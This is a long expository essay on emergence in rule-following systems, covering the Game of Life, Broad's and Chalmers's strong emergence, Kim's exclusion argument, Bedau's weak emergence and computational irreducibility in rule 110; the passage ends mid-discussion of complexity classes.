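# Whether anything genuinely new can arise in evolving and learning systems, and what emergence means

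## What "new" could mean in a system that follows rules

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or behaviour that its parts lack. A piece of gold is shiny, though a single gold atom is not. Graphite is soft and black and diamond is hard and transparent, though both consist only of carbon atoms. George Henry Lewes gave the word its philosophical sense in 1875, and physicists, biologists, social scientists and computer scientists now use it, sometimes with different meanings. Most of them agree that emergence involves something new. The physicist Ross McKenzie, in *Emergence* (2025), defines it by novelty, meaning only that the whole has a property its individual parts do not have. This leaves much open about what counts as new. In *Metaphysical and scientific accounts of emergence*, the philosopher John Symons points out that every moment is new in the trivial sense that it falls at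 a different time from earlier ones. Emergence, however, is supposed to bring a new kind of entity or property.

Suppose a system follows a deterministic rule, which allows exactly one next state from any state. Then the rule and the starting state together fix every later state, and nothing enters from outside. Yet the world once contained no stars, cells or languages, and now it contains all of them. If the start had already settled that they would appear, it is unclear in what sense they were new, and if they really were new, it is unclear where they came from. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) traces the discomfort to people thinking both that underlying processes generate emergent things and that emergent things are somehow autonomous from those processes. Holding both ideas can look like a contradiction, or like getting something from nothing.

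Adding chance does not remove the difficulty. If some steps are random, one can list their outcomes and treat the list as another input, as Bedau does. The rule, the starting state and the list then determine everything that happens.

### A world small enough to write down

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, and Martin Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced it to the public. It is a game without players. The board is an endless grid of square cells, each of them live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells change together according to one rule:

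- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with any other number of live neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which every cell updates at each step by the same rule, based on its own state and its neighbours' states. The simplest family, the elementary cellular automata, has a single row of cells that are either live or dead, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of the cells immediately to its left and right. Three two-state cells can form eight patterns, and a rule sets the middle cell's next state for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. Under rule 18, a cell is live at the next step only if it is dead now and exactly one of its two neighbours is live. A single live cell therefore becomes two live cells with a gap between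 them, and the gap widens at the next step.

A system's state space is the set of all states it could be in. A ten-by-ten board in the Game of Life has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The rule assigns each state one next state, and a run of the game is the sequence of states that results. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, the physicist Sean Carroll and Achyuth Parola (2024) treat every theory of a changing system this way, as a space of states plus a rule of evolution.

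Here is what happens to one arrangement of five live cells over four steps (# is live, a dot is dead):

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

The first step is easy to check by hand. The top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row each have one live neighbour and die. The other three live cells have two or three and survive. Two dead cells, one at the left end of the second row and one just under the middle of the bottom row, have exactly three live neighbours and come alive. After two steps the shape is a shifted mirror image of the original. Geometers call this transformation a glide reflection, which is why Conway named the pattern the glider. After four steps the original shape is back,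 one cell further down and one further right, and the cycle repeats.

Cells in the Game of Life don't move. They only switch between live and dead, and the rule doesn't mention gliders. Yet a glider on a screen looks very much like a travelling object. The philosopher Eric Steinhart uses this impression in *Ontology in the Game of Life* (2012) to raise the old question of when an appearance justifies believing that a thing exists.

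Gliders also form from starting patterns that don't contain one. Richard Guy noticed the first glider in 1969, while Conway's group was following the growth of the R pentomino, a different arrangement of five cells. Bedau shows that by step 100 the R pentomino has become five square blocks, a group of blinking bars, one glider and some unstable debris. It settles down only after 1,103 steps, having sent out six gliders.

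### Four senses of "new"

Someone who calls the R pentomino's first glider new might mean any of four things:

- (a) Nothing of that kind was present earlier.
- (b) Nobody could deduce it from the parts and their rule, however completely they knew them.
- (c) Nobody could predict it without running the system.
- (d) The existing description has no way to express it, or the existing space of possibilities does not contain it.

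The glider is new in the first sense. The starting pattern has five live cells that do not form a glider, and a hundred steps later there is a glider. The word "novelty" best fits this sense, which is the first appearance of a new kind of thing, whether or not it leads to anything else.

In the second sense the glider is not new, because the four steps above are a deduction of its shape and motion from the rule. The gliders that come out of the R pentomino can be deduced in the same way, though the deduction is longer. As Bedau says, the birth-death rule and the initial configuration yield every event in a Life world, at every scale. Philosophers who believe in strong emergence think that some higher-level truths, perhaps those about consciousness, cannot be deduced in this way even in principle, but no truth about a Life world is of that kind.

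Only some cases are new in the third sense. Once somebody has worked out the four steps of a glider alone on an empty board, they can predict without running the game that after four million steps it will be a million cells away along the diagonal. Conway had tracked the R pentomino for 460 steps when Gardner's column appeared and still could not tell how it would end, and people found out by running it to the finish. Bedau uses the term weak emergence for behaviour like this, which follows from the parts but can be worked out only by step-by-step simulation.

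The fourth sense conflates a vocabulary with a space of possible states. The rule's vocabulary covers live cells, dead cells, neighbours and steps. "Glider" is not in it, but Steinhart builds a definition from those materials. Because a glider lasts and changes, the definition requires a chain of five-cell shapes, in which the Life rule produces each shape from the one before and the shapes repeat in a cycle of four. The definition is laborious, but it works. To study the space, Randall Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, took a patch of 78 cells, large enough for a glider and two layers of surroundings, and sorted all 2⁷⁸ of its states. About one state in two million has a glider at the centre. The glider survives the next step in only about one in 790 of those, because random surroundings nearly always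 destroy it. States with gliders are rare, but they belong to the space whether or not any run reaches them. It is disputed whether biological evolution also has a space that someone could lay out beforehand.

The four senses do not always go together, so no single test covers them all. McKenzie lists unpredictability and irreducibility among the features that people associate with emergence, and finds that neither has been shown to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. In Life, three live cells in an L become a two-by-two block at the next step and stay that way forever. The block is a new kind of thing on that board, but it is easy to foresee. The R pentomino's final debris includes eight such blocks. The last of these was not a new kind of thing, but people had to run the pattern to learn where it would lie.

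Each sense of "new" needs its own evidence. Showing that something has appeared for the first time requires a record of the past and a definition strict enough to pick out earlier instances. Beer does this in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* when tracking how the density of gliders changes over time on boards that start at random. Showing that a property is not deducible requires an argument that no derivation exists. Failing to find one is poor evidence because, as Carroll and Parola point out, the property may simply not have been derived yet. Showing that an outcome can be found only by running the system requires a comparison with the shortcut that needs the least computation. Whether something can be expressed has no answer until the language or space is specified.

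Much of the disagreement over emergence comes from switching between these meanings of "new". The terms "novel" and "irreducible" are slippery, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, and different ways of defining them produce different notions of emergence.

### New to whom?

Even after choosing a sense of "new", one can ask to whom the thing is new. The physicist James Crutchfield raises this question in *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994) using deterministic chaos, in which an exact rule produces behaviour that looks random. Each state of a chaotic system has exactly one successor, so the behaviour is unpredictable only to an observer who cannot measure precisely enough or calculate fast enough.

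Observers can also miss patterns that are already there. Some scientists at first denied that there were patterns in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that produces travelling waves, but the reaction itself did not change when the denials stopped. Crutchfield compares the observer to a receiver with a codebook, for whom any signal outside the book is noise. For example, the raw output of elementary rule 18 hides small defects that wander along the row and annihilate one another when they collide, and a suitable filter reveals them. Carroll and Parola go further and regard novelty as a matter of individual judgment, so they try to classify emergence without it.

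Some patterns, though, affect the system that produces them. Crutchfield calls this intrinsic emergence, and his example is a market. Trading produces prices, and traders then use those prices to decide what to do next, so no outside observer has to notice them. A lone glider on an empty board has no such role. Gliders are a better example in the circuits that Life enthusiasts build, where streams of them carry signals between logic gates, although people arranged the gates.

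Something can also be new in the sense that it has never existed before. Conway conjectured that no finite pattern in Life could grow without limit and offered $50 for a proof or disproof. In November 1970 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper won the money with the glider gun, which sends out a glider every 30 steps forever. As far as anyone knows, no such pattern had run before, so the gun was new to history as well as to everyone who saw it, even though the rule had not changed. A schoolchild who rediscovers the glider on squared paper finds something new only to the child. Stephen Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century* treats the decades of engineering in Life since then as an unusually clean record of what Wolfram calls innovation, because one fixed framework describes every device in it.

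### Levels, bits and programs

Arguments about emergence rely on a few technical ideas, all of which have simple examples.

Coarse-graining means grouping many detailed states into one larger-scale state. Temperature is the standard example, because it replaces the speeds of all the particles in a gas with a single number. Abbas Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives a smaller example, which divides tiny magnets that point up or down into blocks of four. A block counts as "up" if at least three of its magnets are up and "down" otherwise, which reduces each block's sixteen possible states to two.

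Only some ways of grouping a system's states keep enough information to predict which group comes next. If a clock hand moves one hour at each step, the odd and even hours form two groups that follow a simple rule of their own, because the hand switches groups at every step. If the hours are instead grouped into one to six and seven to twelve, knowing the current group is not enough to predict the next one. For Carroll and Parola, a larger-scale theory emerges from a finer one when grouping first and then applying the larger-scale rule gives at least approximately the same result as applying the fine rule first and then grouping.

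A higher level supervenes on a lower one when the higher level cannot differ without some difference in the lower. Whether a Life board contains a glider supervenes on its cells, because two boards that match cell for cell cannot differ in whether they contain one. The reverse does not hold, since many different boards contain a glider. Supervenience is also weaker than deducibility, since someone can accept that the higher level never varies on its own and still doubt that anyone could deduce it from the lower one.

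Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two fair coins tossed separately share 0 bits. A fair coin and an accurate report of how it landed share 1 bit. If the report is wrong one time in ten, they share about 0.53 bits, because about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after reading it.

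Entropy and mutual information both depend on probabilities, so they describe a source of outcomes. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object and is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, since hardly any such record has a description much shorter than itself. Complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the object.

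## Strong emergence and laws that cannot be deduced from the parts

Strong emergentists think that the real world contains truths about wholes that do not follow from any amount of information about the parts and their laws, unlike the Game of Life. The idea goes back to the nineteenth century, and its early defenders took most of their examples from chemistry.

John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) distinguished two ways in which causes combine. When two forces pull on a particle, the effect is the sum of what each would have done alone, which Mill called a homopathic effect. But when sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid react, they give salt and water, which are in no sense the sum of what the two chemicals do separately. Mill called such effects heteropathic and believed that living bodies also produce them. According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,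 Mill's higher-level laws add to the lower-level ones without replacing them. Newton's second law, for instance, relates an object's acceleration to the total force on it but does not specify what kinds of force exist. If living tissue had a special force of its own, physicists would include it in the total.

Lewes renamed Mill's two kinds of effect "resultants" and "emergents". One of his examples of an emergent was nitric acid, which nobody could have predicted from nitrogen and oxygen before doing the experiment. C. Lloyd Morgan's *Emergent Evolution* (1923) applied the idea to the history of nature, in which life, mind and reflective thought each arrived as something new. The philosopher Samuel Alexander held that a new quality such as life emerges when physical processes reach a certain complexity, and that we can only accept its existence with "natural piety". But he conceded that a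 calculator of unlimited ability, knowing only physics and the state of the universe before life, might predict where all matter would later be, and would miss only the qualities of living and thinking things. Mill would not have agreed, because on his view emergence changes how matter moves.

### Broad's definition

The most exact version came from Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. Broad asks why a cat and an oyster behave so differently near a mouse, or gold and silver in nitric acid. Some vitalists explained living behaviour by an extra ingredient, the "entelechy", which only living bodies contain. Broad found this unsatisfactory, since nobody had ever isolated an entelechy or moved one from a living body into a corpse. If no special ingredient is at work, the difference must lie in how the parts are arranged, and there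 are two views of that. Mechanists think one could deduce the behaviour of any arrangement from how its parts behave elsewhere. Emergentists deny it for some arrangements. Their theory, as Broad defines it, makes four claims:

- Certain wholes consist of constituents A, B and C in a relation R to each other.
- All wholes with constituents of those kinds, in that kind of relation, share certain characteristic properties.
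- A, B and C can also occur in complexes where they stand in some other kind of relation.
- Nobody could deduce the characteristic properties of the whole, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of any other form.

A mechanist accepts everything except the last claim.

The mention of other wholes matters because someone who has never seen a clock can work out from its design how it will run only if they have studied springs and rigid bodies in other machines. Broad notes that even two taps running together need not deliver the sum of what each delivers alone, since they may share a pipe. Predicting a whole always requires a law about how the contributions of its parts combine, and people learn such laws by experiment. In mechanics a single simple law has worked for wholes of every kind, so it is safe to extend it to a new machine. Broad knew of no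 such law in chemistry. As far as anyone could tell in 1925, no study of silver, chlorine or their other compounds would reveal the properties of silver chloride. One had to examine silver chloride itself, and the resulting law applied only to further samples of it.

Broad thought that silver and chlorine determine silver chloride's properties. The two elements in the right proportions and arrangement always give those properties, and nothing else has them. But one cannot deduce the properties from the elements, so a separate law has to link the two levels. Broad called this a "trans-ordinal" law. People can discover it only after observing an instance of the whole, but they can then use it to make predictions like any other law.

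Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, report that critics soon objected to this criterion, complaining that Broad had given no reason why we should know the laws of motion without experience of colliding objects, but not the laws of chemistry without experience of compounds. The complaint seems to misread Broad, who says plainly that we learn from experiment how forces combine. His contrast is between one law that covers every combination and a separate law for each.

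Broad also distinguished emergence from mere difficulty of deduction by imagining a "mathematical archangel" who can carry out any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If mechanism is true of chemistry, the archangel can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen will combine, in what proportions, and that the product is a gas that dissolves easily in water. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel has to observe a sample to learn these things. The archangel could deduce any weakly emergent behavior, however long a simulation of it would take.

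Even if chemistry were mechanistic, the archangel could not predict the smell of ammonia. It could foresee the changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves, but not that a smell would accompany them, let alone that particular smell. Broad left open whether chemistry is mechanistic, but he regarded the archangel's inability to predict the smell as settled.

### Quantum mechanics and the chemical examples

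Within two years of Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to show by calculation why two hydrogen atoms bond. In a 1992 paper that shaped most later accounts, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that such advances caused the decline of British emergentism. He thought the doctrine was coherent but false, because it required configurational forces, which act only when particles form certain arrangements, and there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for them.

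Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute the history. They say philosophers attacked emergentism from the start as incoherent and unsupported. The logical empiricists, who wanted a single unified science, then made it disreputable, while early quantum mechanics seemed compatible with it. Hilbert and Sartenaer do not contest McLaughlin's further claim that emergentism is false, which matters more here than when it declined. Broad's chemical case always depended on the qualification "so far as we know", so it fails for any bond that someone derives from laws that also hold outside that molecule. But Heitler and London's calculation has no bearing on the smell of ammonia.

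### Consciousness as the remaining case

The modern definition is close to Broad's. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent from a low-level domain when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths in that domain. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. Two thought experiments support this. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. There also seems to be no contradiction in a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.

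Chalmers still thinks consciousness depends on the brain. In his view, duplicating someone's brain state would probably duplicate their experience, but only because of a law of nature that physics does not contain. Such "psychophysical" laws would play the same role as Broad's trans-ordinal laws. Chalmers agrees with the mechanists about chemistry and biology. He holds that a being who knew all the physical facts and the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else.

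The argument depends on inferring what is true from what we can conceive or deduce. A physicalist can reply that the scientist merely lacks another way of representing a fact she already knows, or that a world without consciousness seems possible only because we understand brains badly. The physicalist can also point out that Broad once found it hard to see how anyone could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. Chalmers would answer that the cases differ, because chemists need only explain how things behave and move, and an account of behaviour leaves out what an experience feels like.

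Carroll and Parola object that if consciousness were strongly emergent, quantum field theory, the best current theory of particles, would make wrong predictions for electrons inside a brain. This follows only if consciousness affects electrons. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent causation, in which a high-level configuration changes what happens at lower levels (often called downward causation). A world could have emergent qualities without emergent causation. Every electron would then move as physics predicts, and experience would accompany the motion without influencing it. This view, epiphenomenalism, avoids the objection but is hard to accept, because it implies that the feeling of pain plays no part in causing anyone to say, or even believe, that they are in pain.

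### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that anyone who wants emergent features to have effects runs into trouble. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument has five premises:

1. Dependence: an emergent feature occurs only when some base feature occurs, and by law the base feature is enough for it.
2. Reality: emergent features are real.
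3. Efficacy: emergent features have effects.
4. Distinctness: emergent features are not identical to their base features.
5. Closure: every lower-level physical effect has a purely lower-level physical cause.

For example, someone reaches for a glass because they are thirsty. By efficacy, the thirst causes the arm to move. By closure, the movement also has a purely physical cause, presumably the brain state on which the thirst depends. By distinctness, the thirst and the brain state are two things. So the movement has two causes, each sufficient alone, as when two people independently throw rocks that hit a target at the same moment. Such coincidences happen occasionally, but Kim found it implausible that one happens whenever a mental state leads to an action.

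The problem remains if thirst causes only other mental states, such as a later feeling of relief. Relief depends on a brain state of its own, and the brain state underlying thirst causes that one and so brings about the relief as well. Kim gave up the premise that thirst is distinct from the physical state and concluded that it is nothing over and above that state.

Stephen Pepper had posed a similar dilemma in 1926. In Hilbert and Sartenaer's summary, emergentists can make emergents depend firmly on their bases, which gives up the emergents' autonomy and collapses into materialism, or they can protect that autonomy and drift towards dualism. Pepper chose materialism, as Kim did later. Kim's argument is more useful because it shows what each position rejects. Eliminativists deny reality, epiphenomenalists deny efficacy, substance dualists deny dependence, and most strong emergentists deny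 closure. Weak emergentists accept all five premises and argue that the two causes do not compete.

### Three ways out

The most direct reply is to deny closure, which is not unscientific. The basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs, and their form does not limit what kinds there are. To illustrate the denial, suppose a modified version of Conway's Game of Life keeps his rule but adds that a two-by-two block vanishes whenever there is a glider within twenty cells. A player who had studied blocks on some boards and gliders on others would know Conway's rule perfectly but would still be wrong about boards containing both. The added clause is a law about a configuration, much like the laws Broad described.

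Someone might instead give every cell a longer rule that depends on all the cells within about twenty squares of it. The vanishing would then follow from the rule for cells. Philosophers who raise this "collapse objection" argue that any power of the whole belonged to the parts all along, as a disposition to behave that way in that arrangement. Broad had already considered this, and thought it mattered little whether we say that silver has countless "latent" properties, each of which appears only in combination with the right substances, or that new laws apply to new compounds. Chalmers makes a similar point about rewritten low-level laws. Rewriting changes what we call the rule, but a player who had studied only small or separate patterns still could not have known the new one.

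Paul Humphreys proposed another reply to Kim's argument in 1997. He argued that when properties of the parts produce an emergent property, they fuse and cease to exist as separate things. No base property then remains to compete with the emergent one as a cause, so Kim's argument does not apply. Humphreys modeled this fusion on quantum entanglement, in which two particles have a joint state that cannot be divided into a state for each.

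Fusion answers Kim's argument if it happens, but it is doubtful that it happens in brains, where neurons seem to keep their ordinary properties during thought. Fusion also falls short of strong emergence in Broad's or Chalmers's sense, because the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, yields the entangled state from the particles' earlier states and their interaction. The particles lose their individual states, which is a striking kind of novelty, but this change could have been predicted in principle.

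Jessica Wilson distinguishes weak from strong emergence by a feature's causal powers, meaning what it enables its bearer to bring about. A weakly emergent feature has some but not all of the powers of its base. For example, the brain state behind thirst can make someone reach for a glass and can produce a particular electrode reading, but thirst has only the first power. If a few neurons had fired differently, the reading would have changed, but the person would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass. Because thirst's power to move the arm is one of the brain state's own powers, only one power is at work, and the movement has no surplus cause. A strongly emergent feature, by contrast, has at least one fundamental power that its base lacks.

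On Wilson's account, weak emergence adds no new powers to the world. Critics therefore ask why thirst should count as a further thing rather than a less detailed description of the brain state. Wilson replies that reaching for a drink depends on the thirst and not on the exact firing pattern. Strong emergence does add a new power, and if that power acts on matter, the physical world is not causally closed. Wilson's account clarifies the dispute, but whether any such power exists remains a question of fact.

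### Claims about physics

The physicists George Ellis and Barbara Drossel think that strong emergence already occurs in ordinary matter. Drossel notes that nobody derives the behaviour of a solid from a quantum description of all its particles. Physicists instead assume that the nuclei have more or less definite places, bring in a temperature, and only then apply quantum mechanics to the electrons. Ellis emphasises that the underlying laws are the same at every position in space but a crystal's structure is not, and that this structure governs how electrons move through the crystal. Both regard the claim that microscopic laws fix everything in a large body as an extrapolation that no experiment has established.

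They are right that physicists put some ingredients in by hand. But this shows only that physicists lack a full derivation, not that one is impossible. A crystal's asymmetry doesn't require a new law either. The rule in Conway's Game of Life also treats all cells alike, yet a board with a single block on it is not the same everywhere.

Chemistry offers a sharper example. Acetone and propionaldehyde, both of which Broad mentioned, contain the same atoms in the same numbers, joined differently. Scerri explains in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that such compounds have identical Hamiltonians, the mathematical objects that represent a system's energy in quantum mechanics. So one cannot strictly derive a molecule's structure from its Hamiltonian, and the philosopher Robin Hendry has argued that structure is emergent.

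Chalmers argues that low-level facts may yield the high-level facts even if low-level laws do not. On this view, the two molecules could obey the same law but be in different states, as a glider and a block are in Life. This reply is harder to defend in quantum mechanics than in Life, because chemists usually get definite shapes by holding the nuclei still before they solve the equations, and what justifies that step is disputed. The example shows a gap in the derivation, but not that anything in a molecule moves contrary to quantum mechanics.

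Rizi rejects strong emergence, arguing that invoking it to explain consciousness or social behaviour introduces causes with no basis in the underlying system and so departs from scientific method. Rizi does accept a mild form of downward causation, in which a larger structure constrains its components as the walls of a container constrain a gas. This is compatible with closure, since the walls consist of atoms that push on the gas through ordinary forces. But Rizi's case against the strong form depends partly on defining the physical as whatever one can measure. Under that definition, a force that appeared only in brains would be physical, and strong emergence in Broad's sense would still be true. McLaughlin's objection that nobody has found such a force is better.

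According to Chalmers, the most promising physical candidate for strong emergence is quantum measurement. On some interpretations, a system follows the Schrödinger equation until it is measured, and then its state jumps. Nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement. If a measurement requires some large-scale arrangement, the rule for the jump is a configurational law already present in physics. Other interpretations have no jump, so the candidate depends on which interpretation is correct, and physicists have not settled that.

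### What a strongly emergent theory would have to add

Carroll and Parola show what the mathematics would look like. They write the next state of each part, such as an electron, as a sum of three terms:

```
next state of a part =   its own evolution
                       + the effect of the parts it interacts with
                       + filter × (extra effect)
```

The first two terms are ordinary physics. The filter is a number that depends on the state of the whole system. It is zero when only a few particles are involved, as in a collider, so experiments on small systems would never detect the extra effect. It becomes non-zero in special arrangements, perhaps in a brain.

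Carroll and Parola classify the theory by what the extra effect depends on. If it depends only on other parts, as in the doctored Life, they call the emergence nonlocal and group it with the weak kinds, because the complete state of the parts still fixes everything. In "augmented" emergence, their version of the strong kind, the effect also depends on new variables that the state of the parts does not fix. Life would have this kind of emergence if a hidden switch, recorded in no cell, decided whether blocks vanish near gliders. Two boards could then match in every cell and still develop differently.

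So the labels differ between accounts. Broad and Chalmers think that the parts determine the whole by law, which augmented emergence denies. Broad had in mind a law that applies only to certain arrangements and involves no hidden variable, but Carroll and Parola would count this as weak emergence. Anyone claiming to have found strong emergence needs to specify whether they mean an unexpected law or an additional variable.

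Either kind of theory would need well-defined dynamics without runaway instabilities. It would also have to respect gauge invariance, a symmetry on which the known forces depend, and conservation laws such as that of energy, or violate them by too little for experiments to have detected. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to expect such a term and many reasons to doubt it, at least for fundamental particles.

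### What observation would establish it

Evidence for emergent causation would be a measured departure from the behavior calculated from the laws found in simpler systems. Nobody can calculate from particle physics what a whole brain will do next, so failing to predict a thought is not evidence. It would be better to study a small component, such as a single charged molecule in a living neuron, where someone could closely calculate the motion that known forces would produce and compare it with the measured motion.

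The departure would then have to depend on how the parts are arranged, appearing whenever they form the structure in question and disappearing when the same parts are arranged differently. Even then, the cause could be an overlooked force that acts between particles everywhere but is too weak to notice in most places. The weak nuclear interaction was once unrecognised in this way, and physicists now describe it as acting between individual particles. To rule out such a force, experimenters would have to show that no rule for small groups of particles, extended in the usual way, reproduces the effect. For quantum measurement, they can test directly for a breakdown of the Schrödinger equation by checking whether larger and larger objects still show the interference it predicts.

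If consciousness is an emergent quality without effects, none of these experiments could detect it. Every instrument would give the same reading in a physically identical world without experience, so the case for this kind of strong emergence has to rest on the thought experiments.

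## Weak emergence and behaviour that must be simulated to be known

Strong emergence requires laws or qualities that no experiment has detected. Bedau thought it "uncomfortably like magic" and noticed that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them then about twenty-five years old, which suggests that working scientists do not need the idea. Bedau's alternative, weak emergence, requires nothing beyond the parts and their laws.

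### The definition term by term

Bedau defines weak emergence for one macrostate of one system at a time. The macrostate is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's microdynamic and external conditions, and if simulating the system is the only way to derive it. The terms have these meanings:

- The system consists of small parts, whose number and identity may change over time.
- A microstate is the state of the individual parts. In the Game of Life it is a list of which cells are live.
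- A macrostate is a property made up entirely of microstates, such as containing a glider. Most interesting macrostates leave out detail.
- The microdynamic is the rule by which microstates change. Usually it is local, so that each part responds only to nearby parts.
- External conditions are whatever else a run depends on. A closed deterministic system has only one, its starting state. In an open system they include everything that enters from outside, and in a random one they include the outcome of every chance event.
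- Simulating the system means applying the microdynamic over and over, with the external conditions as input, and checking whether the macrostate appears.

When Bedau says that weakly emergent behaviour can be derived only by simulation, he means that no other derivation exists, whether or not anyone has looked for one. Even Broad's archangel would have to run the simulation, though it would finish sooner than we would.

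Broad's archangel would be able to predict weakly emergent behaviour, so weak emergence is not emergence in Broad's sense. Bedau acknowledges that some people won't call running a copy of the system a prediction, since it amounts to watching the behaviour happen somewhere else first.

### Five cells and 1,103 steps

Bedau's main example is whether the R pentomino grows forever, meaning that its number of live cells eventually passes any limit. Some patterns, such as the glider gun, do. The R pentomino's early counts rise and fall, so they give little indication of whether it will. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences page *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life* lists 18 live cells at step 8, 10 at step 11, 46 at step 24 and 27 at step 30.

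Studying the R-pentomino's pieces separately does not help much either. LifeWiki's *R-pentomino* page, written by Life enthusiasts, describes two clumps that remain at about step 40. Left alone, one would turn into four blinking bars and the other into four small stable rings. But they are close enough to react, and this produces a large cloud of new growth. The last glider leaves at step 699. By step 1,103 there are 116 live cells, and the number of live cells always stays bounded. Bedau gives the final size as 51 by 109 cells, which must leave out the six gliders, because they travel outward forever.

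The proof that growth stops uses simulation only up to step 1,103. After that, an ordinary argument is enough, because the blocks never change, the bars repeat every two steps, and the gliders are flying apart and will never hit anything. Nobody knows how to avoid simulating the first 1,103 steps. Bedau says he knows of no proof that this simulation is unavoidable, and that there may be none, but he thinks the claim has good empirical support. The support is that people have looked for a quicker method and not found one.

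### What would count as a shortcut

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, illustrates a shortcut with bacteria that divide once per generation and never die. If there is one bacterium at the start, finding the number after twenty generations takes 1,048,575 additions when each newcomer is added separately, or twenty doublings when the total is doubled each generation. Repeated squaring takes five multiplications (2 gives 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536, and 65,536 × 16 gives the answer) and skips most of the generations.

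Behaviour that looks too complicated to predict can also have shortcuts. Under elementary rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. From a random row, this produces patterns that look random. But a cell is live two steps from now if exactly one of the two cells two places away on either side is live now, and the same holds for four steps and four places, and for every higher power of two. A cell's state after 1,024 steps can therefore be worked out from just two cells of the starting row, those 1,024 places to its left and right.

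Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the quickest way to learn its state after n steps is to go through the steps before it. Taken literally, this definition excludes too much, because every elementary automaton has a shortcut. One could group its cells into blocks of three, tabulate what each trio of adjacent blocks becomes after three steps, and use the table to advance three steps at a time. This saves some steps but is still essentially simulation.

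*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) defines irreducibility in a way meant to tolerate small departures from the system's own path. The definition uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Let f(n) be the system's state after n steps. An enumerating machine for f writes out f(1), f(2) and so on in order, up to f(n). Another machine approximates it if, at each stage, it writes something that a very short further calculation would turn into the true state, taking roughly as long as the fastest enumerating machine spends on a single step. The function f is irreducible if every machine that computes it must use such an approximation. It follows that no machine can compute f faster than the fastest enumerating machine.

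Zwirn calls emergence in this sense objective because its definition does not refer to an observer. However, nobody has proved that any particular automaton meets this definition, and Zwirn says it is an open problem whether any irreducible function exists.

The definition also fits Bedau's own example badly, because it concerns how the work grows as n increases without limit, and the R pentomino's state is easy to write down for any step n after 1,103. Langton's ant, one of Zwirn's candidates, has the same problem. It walks over a grid and recolours each square it visits. Starting on a blank grid, it wanders for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight path by repeating a cycle of 104 steps forever. Weak emergence in the R pentomino therefore has to mean that no method takes less computation than simulating those 1,103 steps, and theorems about unlimited n do not bear on that.

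### Rule 110

The best mathematical evidence about shortcuts concerns elementary rule 110. As Cook (2009) states it in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, a dead cell comes alive if its right-hand neighbour is live, and a live cell dies if both its neighbours are live. All other cells stay as they are. A single live cell develops like this:

```
step 0   .....#
step 1   ....##
step 2   ...###
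step 3   ..##.#
step 4   .#####
step 5   ##...#
```

Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The starting row encodes the chosen machine and its tape as a central pattern with a repeating pattern on each side. Small structures then travel along the row, and their collisions simulate the machine's steps.

No program can decide, for every Turing machine and input, whether the machine will ever stop. A universal automaton can simulate any Turing machine, so no program can answer every question about what it will eventually do. The Game of Life is universal too, and Bedau concludes that no algorithm can tell for every Life pattern whether it will settle down. But the theorem rules out only a single method for all patterns. As Tabatabaei Ghomi points out, it allows any number of methods that each work for a broad class of them.

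A question about a fixed number of steps can always be answered, so the issue is how much work that takes. To find one cell of rule 110 after t steps, a simulator updates t² cells, or a million for 1,000 steps. With enough processors working in parallel, it can update a whole row at once and needs only t rounds. A dramatic shortcut would take far fewer rounds. P is the class of problems that one computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of the input's size. NC is the class that a reasonable number of processors can solve in a time bounded by a power of the logarithm of that size. For an input of size one million, the base-two logarithm is about 20.

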